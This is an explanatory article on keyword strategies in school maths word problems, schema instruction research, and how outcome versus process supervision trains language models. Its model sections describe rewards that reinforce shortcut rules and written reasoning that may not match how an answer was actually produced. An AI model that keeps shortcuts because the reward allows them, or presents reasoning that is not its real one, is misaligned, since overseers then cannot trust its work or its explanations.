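# Keyword strategies in school mathematics and the supervision of language model reasoning

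## Word problems, worked solutions and how they are marked

A word problem is a mathematical question put in ordinary language about some situation. Schools set them from the first years of arithmetic, and the companies that build AI language models use the same kind of question to train and test those models. This is a short one:

> Alice has 8 apples. She has 3 more than Bob. How many has Bob?

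Many pupils have learned to choose an operation by looking for a keyword. If Alice has 8 apples, 3 more than Bob, a pupil who takes "more" to mean "add" works out Bob's total as 8 + 3 = 11. Another pupil pictures the two piles, sees that Bob's is 3 apples smaller, and correctly writes 8 − 3 = 5. The first pupil added correctly but was wrong to choose addition.

If a problem says that Alice has 8 apples, 3 more than Bob, a pupil who adds on seeing the word "more" will answer that Bob has 11, when he has 5. If the problem instead says "Bob has 3 more than Alice", the same method gives 11, which is now correct. A pupil who pictures the two piles and sees that Bob's is bigger also adds and gets 11. The first problem can also be reworded as "Bob has 3 fewer than Alice", and a pupil who follows the rule "fewer means subtract" will then correctly answer 5.

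| Second sentence | Answer from the keyword | Answer from the situation |
|---|---|---|
| She has 3 more than Bob. | 8 + 3 = 11 (wrong) | 8 − 3 = 5 |
| Bob has 3 more than Alice. | 8 + 3 = 11 | 8 + 3 = 11 |
| Bob has 3 fewer than Alice. | 8 − 3 = 5 | 8 − 3 = 5 |

Suppose a teacher sets the second version, looks only at the answers, and starts out thinking a pupil is equally likely to match words or picture the situation. Both methods give 11, so seeing that answer should leave the teacher's odds even. More questions of the same sort don't help, because both methods give the right answer every time. If one question in ten has the first wording, a pupil who matches words scores 9 out of 10 and looks much like a strong pupil who slipped once.

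Asking pupils to show their working is of limited help. On the second version, both pupils write "8 + 3 = 11". They added for different reasons, but a marker can learn those reasons only if the pupils write them down or somebody asks.

### From the text to the answer

Education researchers have a fairly settled definition of the word problem. Verschaffel, Depaepe and Van Dooren (2020), in the encyclopedia entry *Word Problems in Mathematics Education*, describe it as a verbal account of a situation with one or more questions, which the solver can answer by applying mathematical operations to the numbers in the text. This excludes bare sums such as 4 + 5 = ? and the quantitative questions of ordinary life, such as whether there is enough petrol in the tank to drive home, where nobody has picked out the relevant numbers in advance. They caution that psychologists use "problem" for a task that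 the solver has no routine for. A pupil who has learned that "more" means add has a routine for the apple question, so it isn't a problem for that pupil in the psychologists' sense, even though the routine gives the wrong number.

A keyword rule is a routine that links a word to an operation. Some pupils learn these rules from a teacher. *Effective Word-Problem Instruction*, an article for American teachers, gives "more", "altogether", "share" and "twice" as typical keywords, with "share" standing for division. Education Week's *Why Word Problems Are Such a Struggle for Students* (2023) describes wall charts of such words that teachers can find on lesson-sharing websites. Other pupils probably work the rules out after enough practice. *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems* (Hickendorff, 2021) has an example about 136 people at a party who are "distributed" in groups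 of four. An experienced pupil can take "distributed" as the signal for division, divide 136 by 4, and get the correct answer of 34 groups without thinking any further about the party.

The pupil who pictured the piles built a situation model, which is a mental representation, not necessarily a picture, of who has what and how the quantities are related. For the apple problem, it has to include that Alice has 8 apples and that she has 3 more than Bob. According to *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025), in most accounts of how pupils solve word problems, they build this model first and then translate it into a mathematical model, which is an expression or equation they can calculate with. If B is the number of apples Bob has, the equation is 8 = B + 3, so Bob has 8 − 3 = 5 apples.

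After reading, there are four stages: situation, equation, calculation and answer. In the apple problem, nearly all of the difficulty is in the first. The reader has to work out that "she" is Alice. The question is about Bob, so the reader also has to see that if Alice has 3 more than Bob, Bob has 3 fewer than Alice. *Word Problem Solving in Contemporary Math Education* (Boonen, de Koning and colleagues, 2016) includes the same kind of reversal in a problem about olive oil. A bottle costs 7 euro at the grocery store, and "that is 2 euro more than at the supermarket", so the supermarket price is 5 euro. In the companion version, the supermarket charges 2 euro more than the grocery store, so its price is 9 euro. The question in both is what seven bottles cost at the supermarket, and the right answers are 35 and 63 euro. A pupil who adds on seeing "more than" gets 63 both times.

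Pupils who go straight from the numbers and keywords to a calculation, which researchers call direct translation, also lose a way of checking their answer. A pupil with a situation model can check the 11 against it and notice that if Bob had 11 apples, Alice with her 8 wouldn't have more than Bob. A pupil without one can check only the addition, which is correct.

### A language model and the same problem

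A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how probable each possible next fragment is. These fragments are called tokens. A short common word is usually one token, a longer word may be several, and numbers are split into tokens in the same way. The program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process until it produces a marker that means stop. Strohmaier and colleagues give the example of a text that ends in "three plus two is", where the most probable next token is "five". If "minus" replaces "plus", "five" becomes unlikely and "one" becomes likely.

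The probabilities are produced by a neural network, which for present purposes is a very large calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers run the network over billions or trillions of examples, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. There is disagreement about what process the trained network carries out when the text is about apples.

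A model can answer the apple problem immediately, with the next token after the question, or it can first write something like "Alice has 3 more than Bob, so Bob has 3 fewer than Alice. 8 − 3 = 5." Text that a model writes before its answer is called a chain of thought, and developers now train models specifically to produce it. It looks like a pupil's working, but it also has a mechanical role that a pupil's working need not have, because the model computes the probabilities for each new token from all the text before it, including its own. Once the model has written "Bob has 3 fewer", "8 − 3" is a much more natural continuation than "8 + 3".

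The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that ends up ground and then drowned. The system without a chain of thought answers "sugar cube". The system with one goes through pencils, coffee beans and candles, and settles on the coffee bean as the better fit, especially given the line about morning light. The first system also gives an explanation, but only after its answer, showing how a sugar cube fits each line of the riddle. So explanatory text next to an answer may have come before or after it, and a reader who wants to know where the answer came from needs to know the order.

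Pre-training alone does not favour correct solutions over common ones. For that, developers use reinforcement learning. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts it with learning from labelled examples, where the learner gets the correct output for each input. In reinforcement learning the learner only gets a number, the reward, after it has acted, and the training adjusts its behaviour so that high rewards become more frequent. With a language model, an action is the next token or the next step, and the reward often arrives when the solution is finished. (The model doesn't receive anything in the way a pupil receives a gold star. The reward is a quantity in the formula that changes the weights.)

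In practice it can go like this. The model writes several solutions to one problem, which differ because of the random picking of tokens. A checking program scores each of them. The training algorithm then changes the weights so that the solutions with good scores become more probable and the others less so. In one common version, which Bista sets out, the size of the push on solution *i* is

A*ᵢ* = (R*ᵢ* − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

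where R*ᵢ* is its reward. Take four solutions to the original apple problem, two that add because of "more" and end in 11, and two that work out the situation and end in 5. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation. The two keyword solutions get −1 and the other two get +1. The keyword rule loses ground, which is what one would want.

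On "Bob has 3 more than Alice", the same four approaches all end in 11 and all score 1. The mean is 1 and each score minus the mean is 0, so the push is 0 for every solution (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). Training on this problem therefore favors neither reading the situation nor matching the word, for the same reason that the teacher with the answer sheets had no preference between them.

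When the reward comes only at the end, the formula applies the same push to every token in the solution. If a solution contains a bad line but still ends in the right number, a positive push makes the bad line more probable along with the good ones. Over many problems this partly corrects itself, because a line that usually leads to wrong answers gets more negative pushes than positive ones. A bad line that usually leads to right answers isn't corrected this way, and a keyword rule might be such a line, depending on the problems.

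### Marking the answer and marking the steps

Outcome supervision is training feedback that depends only on the final answer. A solution to the original apple problem gets full credit if it ends in 5 and none otherwise, regardless of the steps before it.

Process supervision gives feedback on each step of a solution. A marker would approve "Bob has 3 fewer than Alice" and "8 − 3 = 5", but would reject "more means add", even in a version of the problem where adding is correct.

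Both definitions come from work on mathematics problems, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The choice between them depends partly on how easy the marking is. Every final answer in the collection of school problems that Uesato and colleagues used is a whole number, so a program can check it against the answer key. Lightman and colleagues saw no simple way to automate the marking of steps, so they hired people to do it. Developers can instead train a second model, called a process reward model, to score the steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, a paper from July 2026, reports that most reinforcement learning for reasoning still rewards only the outcome.

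Lightman and colleagues concede that automatic answer-checking gives the wrong grade to a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning. It's tempting to conclude that marking the steps solves the problem, and sometimes it does. But consider three solutions to "Bob has 3 more than Alice":

- "More means add. 8 + 3 = 11."
- "Bob's pile is bigger than Alice's by 3. 8 + 3 = 11."
- "8 + 3 = 11."

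Outcome supervision passes all three solutions. Process supervision rejects the first and reasonably passes the second. It must also pass the third, since the only written step is correct, though the solver may have reached it by either route. Even the second solution is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks, since a pupil who added on seeing the word "more", and who knows that the teacher likes a sentence about piles, can write that sentence afterwards. Marking steps assesses what somebody wrote, and a language model's written steps could also differ from the process that produced its answer.

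Three questions remain. What did classroom research find about how often keyword rules work on real school problems, and about what happens when teachers teach something else? How did researchers and teachers detect a shortcut that was producing right answers? And which of their methods work on a language model, which can answer ten thousand word problems but can't be expected to explain reliably how it got an answer?

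## Keyword rules, how often they work and what can be taught instead

A keyword rule matches a word to an operation, whatever situation the problem describes. For example, if the problem contains "altogether", pupils add the numbers. They could follow this rule by reading only that word and the numbers. Keyword rules don't specify which numbers to use when a problem has three, or which comes first in a subtraction, so pupils have to decide that themselves.

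Teaching vocabulary can look much like teaching keyword rules, since in both cases the teacher points at a word and explains it. But a pupil who knows what "more than" means knows that one pile is bigger than another, which is true in both apple problems, whether Bob ends up with 5 apples or 11. Knowing only that "more means add" gives the pupil a calculation without an understanding of how the piles compare. Sarah Powell, a special education researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, has contributed to much of the recent research on keywords. In *Word Problems?*, a set of slides for teachers, Powell (2022) advises having pupils find the keywords and talk about them, for example by asking what "more than" tells you about, but never tying a keyword to an operation.

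Underlining doesn't commit a pupil to an operation either. *Assisting Students Struggling with Mathematics*, a US government guide for teachers from the What Works Clearinghouse, suggests that pupils underline the information they will use and cross out the rest. This probably doesn't help much on its own. Edutopia describes 2025 research on more than 1,000 solutions by middle school pupils, in which highlighting the essentials helped only a little, but pupils who combined it with sketches, notes and arrows were 29 percent more likely to get the problem right. Underlining becomes a problem when pupils underline signal words. R-CUBES, one of many checklists on Powell's slides, includes the step "box action words". A pupil who has boxed "altogether" might go on to think about what is being put together, or might just look up the operation on the classroom's keyword poster.

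### Five words

Each rule in the table works for some problems. Most of the problems are slightly shortened from Powell's slides and from Hendel (2023), in *Actuarial Teaching Conference*, which defends keywords but begins by listing their failures. The problem about Jaylen's money comes from Edutopia's *Rescuing Middle School Math Students From Keyword Traps* (2026). The one about Maelia's reading comes from *Implementing Schema Instruction to Support Young Children With Word Problems*, a 2026 review of teaching experiments by Hardy, Powell and Saglam-Ak.

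| Rule | A problem it gets right | A problem it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "altogether" means add | Mary had 12 apples and got 7 more. How many altogether? 12 + 7 = 19 | John has 7 cartons of half a dozen eggs. How many altogether? Rule: 13. Correct: 42 |
| "left" means subtract | Jaylen had $18, spent some and had $5 left. How much did he spend? 18 − 5 = 13 | Julie left $9 on the table. Her brother left $6 there. How much was on the table? Rule: 3. Correct: 15 |
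| "more" means add | Adrianna has 6 more pencils than Tracy, who has 4. How many has Adrianna? 4 + 6 = 10 | Maelia has 17 pages to read and has read 13. How many more must she read? Rule: 30. Correct: 4 |
| "each" means multiply | Toni has 2 boxes with 12 crayons in each. How many crayons? 2 × 12 = 24 | Toni puts 24 crayons equally into 2 boxes. How many in each? Rule: 48. Correct: 12 |
| "of" means multiply | What is 3/4 of 12? 3/4 × 12 = 9 | 12 is 3/4 of what number? Rule: 9. Correct: 16 |

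In the problem about Julie's money, "left" is a form of "leave" and doesn't refer to a remainder, so a teacher could fix the rule by adding a second meaning. That fix doesn't help with another problem from Powell's slides, in which Samantha bakes some cookies, eats 3 and has 17 left, and the question is how many she baked. Here "left" has the meaning on the poster, because 17 cookies remain after some are taken away. The answer is still 17 + 3 = 20, because the missing number is the one she started with.

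Some keyword charts list "each" under both multiplication and division, including the one in *Why “Keyword” Strategies for Word Problems Don’t Work*, a post on the teacher's blog What I Have Learned Teaching. A pupil with that list knows that the problem about Toni's crayons calls for one or the other, but has to work out which from what the problem says about the boxes.

The word "of" causes similar trouble later, when pupils reach fractions. Scholastic, the educational publisher, notes in a white paper that "of" does not always indicate multiplication. In "12 is 3/4 of what number?", the word does express a multiplication, 3/4 × *n* = 12, but the pupil has to divide 12 by 3/4 to find the answer, 16. A pupil who learned "of means multiply" as a way to write down the relation would be fine, but one who learned it as an instruction to multiply the two visible numbers would get 9, which can't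 be right because 12 is only part of the number they are looking for.

In "3 of the 12 eggs broke", there is no multiplication to undo. "Of" just picks out some eggs from the box, and the rule gives 36 broken eggs out of 12. What the pupil should calculate depends on a question that hasn't been asked yet. If it is how many eggs survived, the answer is 12 − 3 = 9, and if it is what fraction broke, the answer is 3/12, or 1/4. (The same box would also fit "3/4 of the 12 eggs survived. How many is that?", and then the rule works.)

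### How often the rules work

In 2022 Powell, Jessica Namkung and Xin Lin published a count of how often keywords would lead pupils to the right operation on real tests. They checked more than 200 word problems from PARCC and Smarter Balanced, which American states use to test elementary and middle school pupils for federal accountability. Education Week reported in 2023 that the strategy worked for fewer than half of the single-step problems and fewer than 10 percent of the multi-step ones.

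A pupil who picks one of the four operations at random will be right a quarter of the time on a single-step problem, but only one time in sixteen, or about 6 percent, on a two-step problem. A strategy that works on fewer than 10 percent of multi-step problems may therefore be hardly better than guessing. This is because even a keyword chart that correctly gives every operation doesn't show which numbers go with which. If somebody has 3 boxes of 6 markers and gives 4 away, the pupil has to multiply 3 by 6 and then subtract 4 from 18, a number that isn't in the text.

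The exact percentages shouldn't carry too much weight, because they depend on which words are on the list and whether "each" counts as a success when only one of its two operations is right. They also depend on how problems with no keyword are counted, such as Hendel's "How many legs do 6 elephants have?" A count of successes treats that problem as a failure, though a real pupil who found no keyword might think about the elephants instead. Still, only very generous choices would close the gap between single-step and multi-step problems.

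Keywords work better for the youngest pupils. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news site, first-graders can use them to choose correctly between addition and subtraction more than half the time, but keywords rarely work on the multi-step problems that pupils meet in second and third grade. Guessing between two operations would also be right about half the time, so "more than half" could mean anything from nearly useless to very good.

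A keyword rule could work far more often on a classroom worksheet than on a state test. *Effective Word-Problem Instruction* opens with a teacher, Mrs. Blanton, who has written on the board that pupils will solve division word problems and tells the class that "share" means divide. If the day's problems match that objective, her rule will work on every one that contains "share", but so would the rule "always divide". *Effective Word-Problem Instruction* criticises both the use of keywords and the habit of grouping problems by operation. The two habits support each other, because a lesson on a single operation contains few problems on which a keyword could fail.

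In the earlier example of training a language model on final answers alone, each keyword solution got a push of −1 where the rule failed and 0 where it worked. The average push is therefore −0.5 if the rule works on half of the training problems and −0.01 if it works on 99 in 100. In the second case, training still weakens the rule, but very slowly. Both averages assume, as the example did, that solutions based on the situation are always right. If the model's attempts to work out the situation fail more often than the keyword rule does, rewarding correct answers can strengthen the rule.

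Counting test items shows how a pupil who always followed the rules would do, but real pupils may not follow them. In *How Keywords Impact Word-Problem Performance* (2025), Hardy, Douglas and colleagues scored the equations that 112 third-graders wrote for four problems containing "more", so arithmetic slips did not affect the results. Adding was correct in the two problems with consistent wording but not in the two with inconsistent wording. Most pupils wrote a correct equation for the consistent problems, and fewer did for the inconsistent ones. Pupils with mathematics difficulty did worst on the inconsistent wording, especially those who were also learning in a second language.

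Hardy and colleagues conclude that this supports earlier calls to drop the keyword strategy. It shows that "more" trips up the kind of pupil the strategy is meant to help. It can't show that teaching caused the errors, because the comparison was between wordings, not between pupils who had and hadn't learned the rule. Inconsistent wording might be harder for anybody. The troublesome words also aren't limited to those on the posters. Jaffe, Gharibani and Bolger (2023), in *“Acquired” Equals Addition?*, extend the question from words like "more" to verbs that pupils may associate with an operation.

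*Key Words or Not* (Hill, Hatfield and colleagues, 2013) provides some more direct evidence that pupils look for signals. While developing a screening test, the researchers asked 30 pupils in grades 2 to 4 to think aloud as they worked. On one question, which only 67 percent of pupils answered correctly, several said they wished it had "a plus or minus" to show them how to solve it.

### Why teachers use them

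Keyword teaching is common. In a survey reported by Education Week (2025), 70 percent of mathematics teachers said that they ask pupils to look for keywords "every time" they solve a word problem. These teachers may not all teach keyword rules, since a teacher who follows Powell's advice and discusses what "more than" means could also answer yes. But The Hechinger Report notes that posters linking keywords to operations are a staple of American elementary classrooms, so many of the 70 percent probably have one.

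One reason is that the rules work at first. The middle school teacher who wrote the Edutopia article on keyword traps once strongly supported teaching keyword rules. When tests mainly required computation, telling pupils that "left" means subtract gave them somewhere to begin, and problems like the one about Jaylen's $18 followed the pattern. The teacher changed approach when the standards changed. A first-grade teacher may not see the rule fail very often, because pupils meet multi-step problems in later grades.

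Six-year-olds also find it hard to build a situation model, which is the step the rule skips. Hardy and colleagues point out in their review that children this age are learning to decode words, understand text, add and subtract at the same time. A pupil who can read only some of the words in a problem can find "altogether" but may not be able to build a situation model. Such a pupil will get more right answers with the poster than without it, and probably more encouragement. A language model is in the same position when its reasoning fails more often than its shortcut, and for a while the shortcut is the better choice.

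Signal words can also help a pupil understand a problem. *Word problems*, a review of what makes these questions difficult, gives an example in which Mary owns two of five marbles and the pupil must find how many belong to John. Adding the sentence "The rest belong to John" makes the problem clearer, because the reader no longer has to work out that Mary and John own all five between them. A pupil could use "the rest" as a cue to subtract or as missing information about the situation.

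Hendel, who teaches at Towson University, makes the most careful case for keywords, writing for instructors and textbook writers who prepare students for actuarial exams. He accepts the counterexamples but blames them on the assumption that each keyword has exactly one translation. He would teach students several meanings for each word and how to choose between them. He compares a keyword to a street corner, where a driver has to stop, look around and decide which way to go. On the actuarial exams, for instance, "increase by" indicates geometric growth when a percentage follows it and arithmetic growth when an amount does.

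He also objects, fairly, that telling students to read critically and think gives them nothing specific to do. Critical thinking takes a long time to learn, while keywords are specific and quick to learn. When he teaches probability, he starts with a version of a problem that translates almost word for word into notation. For example, "the probability that it is cloudy in the morning given that it rains" becomes Pr(Cloudy | Rain), with "given" becoming the vertical bar. He then shows students how to reword less convenient versions into that form. He reports that the method has been successful and that weaker students benefit from the comparison, though his evidence is teaching experience rather than a trial.

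Hendel's approach suits actuarial exams better than third grade. In his "increase by" example, a reader can make the choice by checking whether the text gives a percentage, and "given" has a fixed technical meaning in probability. School problems, however, use ordinary English. To decide whether "left" calls for adding or subtracting in Samantha's cookie problem, a pupil has to notice that the unknown is the number Samantha started with, and by then the pupil understands the situation and doesn't need the keyword. So for school problems, Hendel's advice is fairly close to Powell's. Hendel also treats keywords as a supplement to classifying problems by type, which is what the critics want to teach instead of keywords.

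### Schema instruction

A schema here is a pattern of relations that many problems share. Most one-step addition and subtraction problems fit one of three schemas. In a combine problem, parts make up a total. In a compare problem, one amount exceeds another by some difference. In a change problem, a starting amount goes up or down to an end amount. Powell and many other American researchers call these Total, Difference and Change. Schema instruction teaches pupils to recognise the pattern before they choose an operation.

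Teachers usually introduce one schema at a time, starting with a story that gives every number. In the What Works Clearinghouse guide's example, a bus is carrying 18 children, 7 get off at the first stop, and 11 are still on the bus. Pupils have nothing to calculate, so they talk about what happened, act it out or draw it. Then the teacher tells the same story without the 11 and asks how many children are still on the bus.

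After that comes a routine for solving. In several of the trials it was RUN: read the problem, underline what it is mostly about, name the problem type. To name the type, pupils ask themselves a question. Powell's are "Are parts put together for a total?", "Are amounts compared for a difference?" and "Does an amount increase or decrease?" Each type has its own diagram or equation. According to Hardy and colleagues, the largest trials used these:

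- Combine: P1 + P2 = T (the two parts make the total)
- Compare: B − s = D (the bigger amount minus the smaller is the difference)
- Change: ST ± C = E (the start, plus or minus the change, is the end)

The pupil copies out the equation, replaces the letters with the numbers from the problem, leaves a blank for the unknown and solves for it. Both apple problems are compare problems with the same two numbers. In "Alice has 8 apples. She has 3 more than Bob", Alice has the bigger amount, so the equation is 8 − ? = 3 and Bob has 5. If Bob has 3 more than Alice, her 8 is the smaller amount, so the equation is ? − 8 = 3 and Bob has 11. The pupil works out who has more apples, writes the equation and gets the operation from it, without having to decide which operation the word "more" calls for.

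The same idea extends to multiplication. An equal-groups problem has the form groups × number in each = product, and both of Toni's problems fit it, as 2 × 12 = ? and 2 × ? = 24. "Each" refers to the number in each group in both problems, but the first calls for multiplication and the second for division, so the word can't be matched to a single operation.

Schematic diagrams serve a similar purpose to the equations. Council for Exceptional Children's *Priming the Problem Structure* (2025) distinguishes them from ordinary drawings, which include irrelevant details such as what the objects look like. For pupils with learning disabilities, a schematic diagram reduces the load on working memory, so it provides the same kind of support as a keyword chart without prescribing an operation such as addition.

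Once pupils can solve the easy version of a problem type, the teacher makes it less familiar by changing which quantity is unknown, adding an irrelevant number, or putting some of the information in a chart. Teachers also mix in types that pupils learned earlier. In one exercise, pupils sort problems by type without solving them, so they can't get credit for a lucky calculation.

### What the trials found

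The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US Department of Education's Institute of Education Sciences, published its guide in 2021. Its fifth recommendation is to teach word problems deliberately, by type, with a solution method for each type. The recommendation also includes teaching the vocabulary, varying how problems present their information, and mixing old types with new. The panel rated the evidence as strong based on 18 studies, with significant gains on both whole-number and fraction word problems. The guide covers small-group help for pupils with low scores, so it doesn't directly settle how to teach a whole class.

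The review by Hardy and colleagues covers 13 experiments with about 2,100 pupils in the first two grades. About 2,000 of them were in four randomised trials by Lynn Fuchs and colleagues, each comparing schema instruction with the schools' existing teaching. In trials like these, an effect size is the difference between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. With an effect of 1, the average pupil given the new teaching would score above about 84 percent of the comparison group, and with an effect of 0.05, above about 52 percent.

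| Trial | Pupils | Effect on problems of the taught types | Effect on broader tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, grade 2 | 270 | 0.46 | 0.27 (not significant) |
| 2014, grade 2 | 1,102 | 0.86 | 0.15 and 0.05 (not significant) |
| 2021, grade 1 | 391 | 1.08, or 1.75 with language teaching added | – |
| 2022, grade 2 | 240 | 1.51, or 1.36 with memory training added | – |

The effects on the problem types taught are very large by the standards of education research. In the 2021 trial, pupils who also got the language teaching began about 1.5 standard deviations behind classmates who weren't at risk of difficulty and finished half a standard deviation ahead of them. That trial is also the best evidence for separating vocabulary from keyword rules. The added lessons taught words such as "altogether", "more" and "fewer" without attaching them to operations, and pupils did better with these lessons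 than without them.

The effects on the broader tests were small. Fuchs and colleagues suggested that this was because the tests were multiple choice and included multiplication, division and fractions, which the lessons hadn't covered. That's reasonable, but it means that these two trials are weak evidence for any general improvement in making sense of word problems. An earlier meta-analysis by Peltier and Vannest, which Hardy and colleagues summarise, is more encouraging. It pooled 21 studies across the elementary grades and found average effects of 1.57 on tests close to what was taught and 1.09 on more distant ones, although the results varied widely.

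Researchers or their staff, not the pupils' own teachers, did the teaching in most of the 13 experiments, often with one pupil at a time. In one small study where a special education teacher ran the lessons, only two of the four pupils whose scores could be analysed improved, while one stayed the same and one got worse. The evidence also comes from a rather small group of researchers. Powell is an author of the keyword count, the study of third-graders and the review, and she wrote *Effective Word-Problem Instruction* with Fuchs. Fuchs led the four big trials and presents the word-problem recommendation in a video on the What Works Clearinghouse site. None of this makes the findings wrong, but more large trials by people who didn't develop the method would be useful.

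None of these trials directly compares teaching schemas with teaching keywords. IRIS Center's *What evidence-based mathematics practices can teachers employ?*, a teacher-training page from Vanderbilt University, states that teaching pupils to identify problem types is more effective than teaching only keywords, and cites a 2007 study by Asha Jitendra and colleagues. In the trials in the table, the comparison group got ordinary teaching. If 70 percent of teachers look for keywords every time, that teaching probably included many keywords, but Hardy and colleagues found that many of the group experiments described it poorly. The pupils who learned schemas also got diagrams, extra practice, checklists and in some cases small prizes for staying on task. So there is good evidence that the whole package works better than typical lessons, but little evidence of how much of the benefit comes from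 dropping keywords. *Effective Word-Problem Instruction* states that no evidence supports linking keywords to operations, which is a weaker claim than saying that the practice has been tested against schemas and found to be worse.

### Can a schema become a keyword?

A pupil who has learned to sort problems into types could do the sorting by matching words, and teaching materials in at least one school district make this easy. Bemidji Area Schools' *Word Problem ID* (2018), a handout on problem structures, correctly defines the combine structure as two smaller parts that make a whole, but then lists its "key identifying words" as "altogether", "together" and "how many". Almost every word problem contains "how many", including the apple problem ("How many has Bob?"). A pupil who follows the handout would class that problem as combine, add 8 and 3, and get 11, the same answer as a pupil with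 a poster. Pupils move on to another structure after three days in a row of at least 85 percent accuracy on their problem sheets. If a sheet contains only combine problems, they can reach that score without identifying the structure.

The Iowa Reading Research Center's table of schemas links the word "difference" to subtraction. This works for some problems, but if a problem gives the size of the smaller pile, says that the difference between the piles is 3, and asks for the size of Bob's larger pile, the student has to add.

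Even when a word reliably indicates the right schema, the pupil still has to work out where the numbers go. "More than" nearly always signals a comparison, but it doesn't show which amount is bigger. A pupil who skips this step and puts the numbers into B − s = D in the order they appear will get 8 − ? = 3 for both apple problems and answer that Bob has 5. That is correct when Alice has 3 more than Bob, but wrong when Bob has 3 more than Alice. A pupil who adds on seeing "more" gets the first problem wrong and the second right. A teacher who distrusted keywords and set only the problem in which "more" misleads would catch the pupil who adds, but would wrongly think the other pupil understood.

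The effects on the broader tests could be small because pupils had learned only to match problems to familiar types, or because they understood the types perfectly but hadn't been taught fractions, so those tests can't decide the question. A better test would keep to the taught schemas and vary everything else about the problems. Some of the experiments in the review by Hardy and colleagues did part of this. Eight of the 13 used problems with the unknown in different positions, and five included features such as irrelevant numbers or information in a chart. Filling in the equation from left to right would fail on many such problems, so matching is unlikely to account for all of the gains. But it may account for some of what individual pupils do. In a study of four second-graders learning English, all four got better at drawing the correct diagram for a problem, but only two got clearly better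 at solving it.

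## Keeping the mathematics and changing the words

A researcher can test whether a solver depends on a keyword by rewording the problem without changing the mathematics. In the apple problem, "Alice has 3 more than Bob" can become "Bob has 3 fewer than Alice" without changing either pile. A pupil who pictures the piles should do about equally well on both versions, but one who follows the keyword poster will get only the second right.

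"Bob has 3 fewer" is consistent wording, because "fewer" suggests the subtraction that the problem needs. "Alice has 3 more" is inconsistent wording, because "more" suggests addition. Researchers call the drop in accuracy from consistent to inconsistent wording the consistency effect. Both versions require 8 − 3, so a pupil who is weak at subtraction will lose marks on both.

Children may find "fewer" harder than "more" wherever it appears, and a test with only subtraction problems would mix that difficulty with the consistency effect. Including addition problems separates the two. When the child has to find the size of Bob's larger pile, "Bob has 3 more than Alice" is the consistent version and "Alice has 3 fewer than Bob" is the inconsistent one.

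### Two ways through the problem

Direct translation uses only the two numbers and the keyword. A solver who builds a situation model must also work out who has more apples and whose apples the question is about before choosing an operation.

Hegarty, Mayer and Monk (1995), in *Comprehension of Arithmetic Word-Problems*, proposed that unsuccessful solvers plan their calculation from the numbers and keywords in a problem, while successful solvers plan it from a model of the situation. If that's right, the two groups should look at different parts of the text and remember different things about it afterwards.

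The difference in scores was already well known. Nesher and Teubal (1975) found that children do worse when the verbal cue in a problem points to the wrong operation. In six studies summarised by Stern (1993), elementary school children made far more errors on inconsistent comparisons than on consistent ones. Hardy and colleagues (2025) found that third-graders had the same trouble with "more".

Adults make these errors too. Lewis and Mayer (1987) gave undergraduates comparison problems and counted reversal errors, in which the solver adds instead of subtracting or subtracts instead of adding. On inconsistent problems, 13 percent of the students made reversal errors, compared with less than 1 percent on consistent ones. These students could obviously add and subtract, and most of them got the inconsistent problems right, which matters for explaining the errors.

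Hegarty and colleagues then tested the other two predictions, also with undergraduates. In their first experiment, they recorded where students looked while reading. *The Development of Strategies for Solving Arithmetic Word Problems* (2023), a chapter that reviews this research, reports that unsuccessful solvers spent significantly more of their attention on the numbers and the relational terms (words such as "more" and "less"). Direct translation needs only those parts. But a student who keeps going back to "more" could also be struggling to work out what it implies about Bob, so the eye movements are consistent with direct translation but don't prove it.

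The second experiment compared how well successful and unsuccessful solvers remembered a problem's meaning and its exact wording. Suppose a problem says "Alice has 3 more than Bob". A student who recalls it as "Bob has 3 fewer than Alice" has remembered the meaning but not the wording. Another student who recalls "Bob has 3 more than Alice" has kept the number and the keyword but reversed who has more. Hegarty and colleagues reported that both experiments supported their hypothesis.

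### Is inconsistent wording just harder to read?

Lewis and Mayer had a different explanation for the errors, which doesn't assume that solvers skip thinking about the situation. They suggested that solvers prefer the relation in its consistent form. Someone who reads "Alice has 3 more than Bob" and needs Bob's number has to turn the sentence round to "Bob has 3 fewer than Alice", and sometimes gets this wrong. If Alice has 8, the mistake gives 8 + 3 = 11, exactly what a pupil with a keyword rule would write.

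According to the 2023 chapter, inconsistent wording also requires the solver to hold the names and numbers in working memory while fitting them together, infer what the text leaves out, and suppress the tempting response, which here is to add. A six-year-old could try to do all of this and fail, and that error would not be evidence of a keyword rule.

Solving times help separate the two explanations. Direct translation should take about as long with "more" as with "fewer", because in both cases the solver looks up an operation and calculates. In a 1992 study by Hegarty, Mayer and Green, undergraduates took longer over inconsistent problems than over consistent ones, which suggests that at least some of them were doing extra work on the relation.

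A solver who always translated directly would fail nearly every inconsistent comparison, but Lewis and Mayer's undergraduates failed far fewer. Both explanations are probably true, of different people or of the same people at different times. The eye movements and memory results strongly suggest that some people match words, but the solving times and the many correct answers make it unlikely that everyone does.

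A teacher can therefore learn little about a pupil from one pair of problems, but much more from six. A pupil who gets all six consistent versions right and reverses the operation in all six inconsistent ones is probably following a rule. A pupil who gets five of the inconsistent versions right, but slowly, has probably understood the problems and slipped once.

### The same test for language models

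Opedal and colleagues (2024) ran this test on language models in *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving*. They wrote a program that generated new problems, so that the problems were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The program first chose a structure, such as a starting amount followed by a purchase and a comparison. It then filled in names, objects and numbers, and turned the result into sentences. In one problem, Avery starts with 15 desks and buys another 18. Natalie has 16 fewer than Avery, and the solver has to work out how many Natalie has.

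The answer is 15 + 18 − 16 = 17. The inconsistent version would read "Avery has 16 more desks than Natalie", and a solver who adds on seeing "more" gets 49. The problems needed addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, so the result didn't depend on one awkward word.

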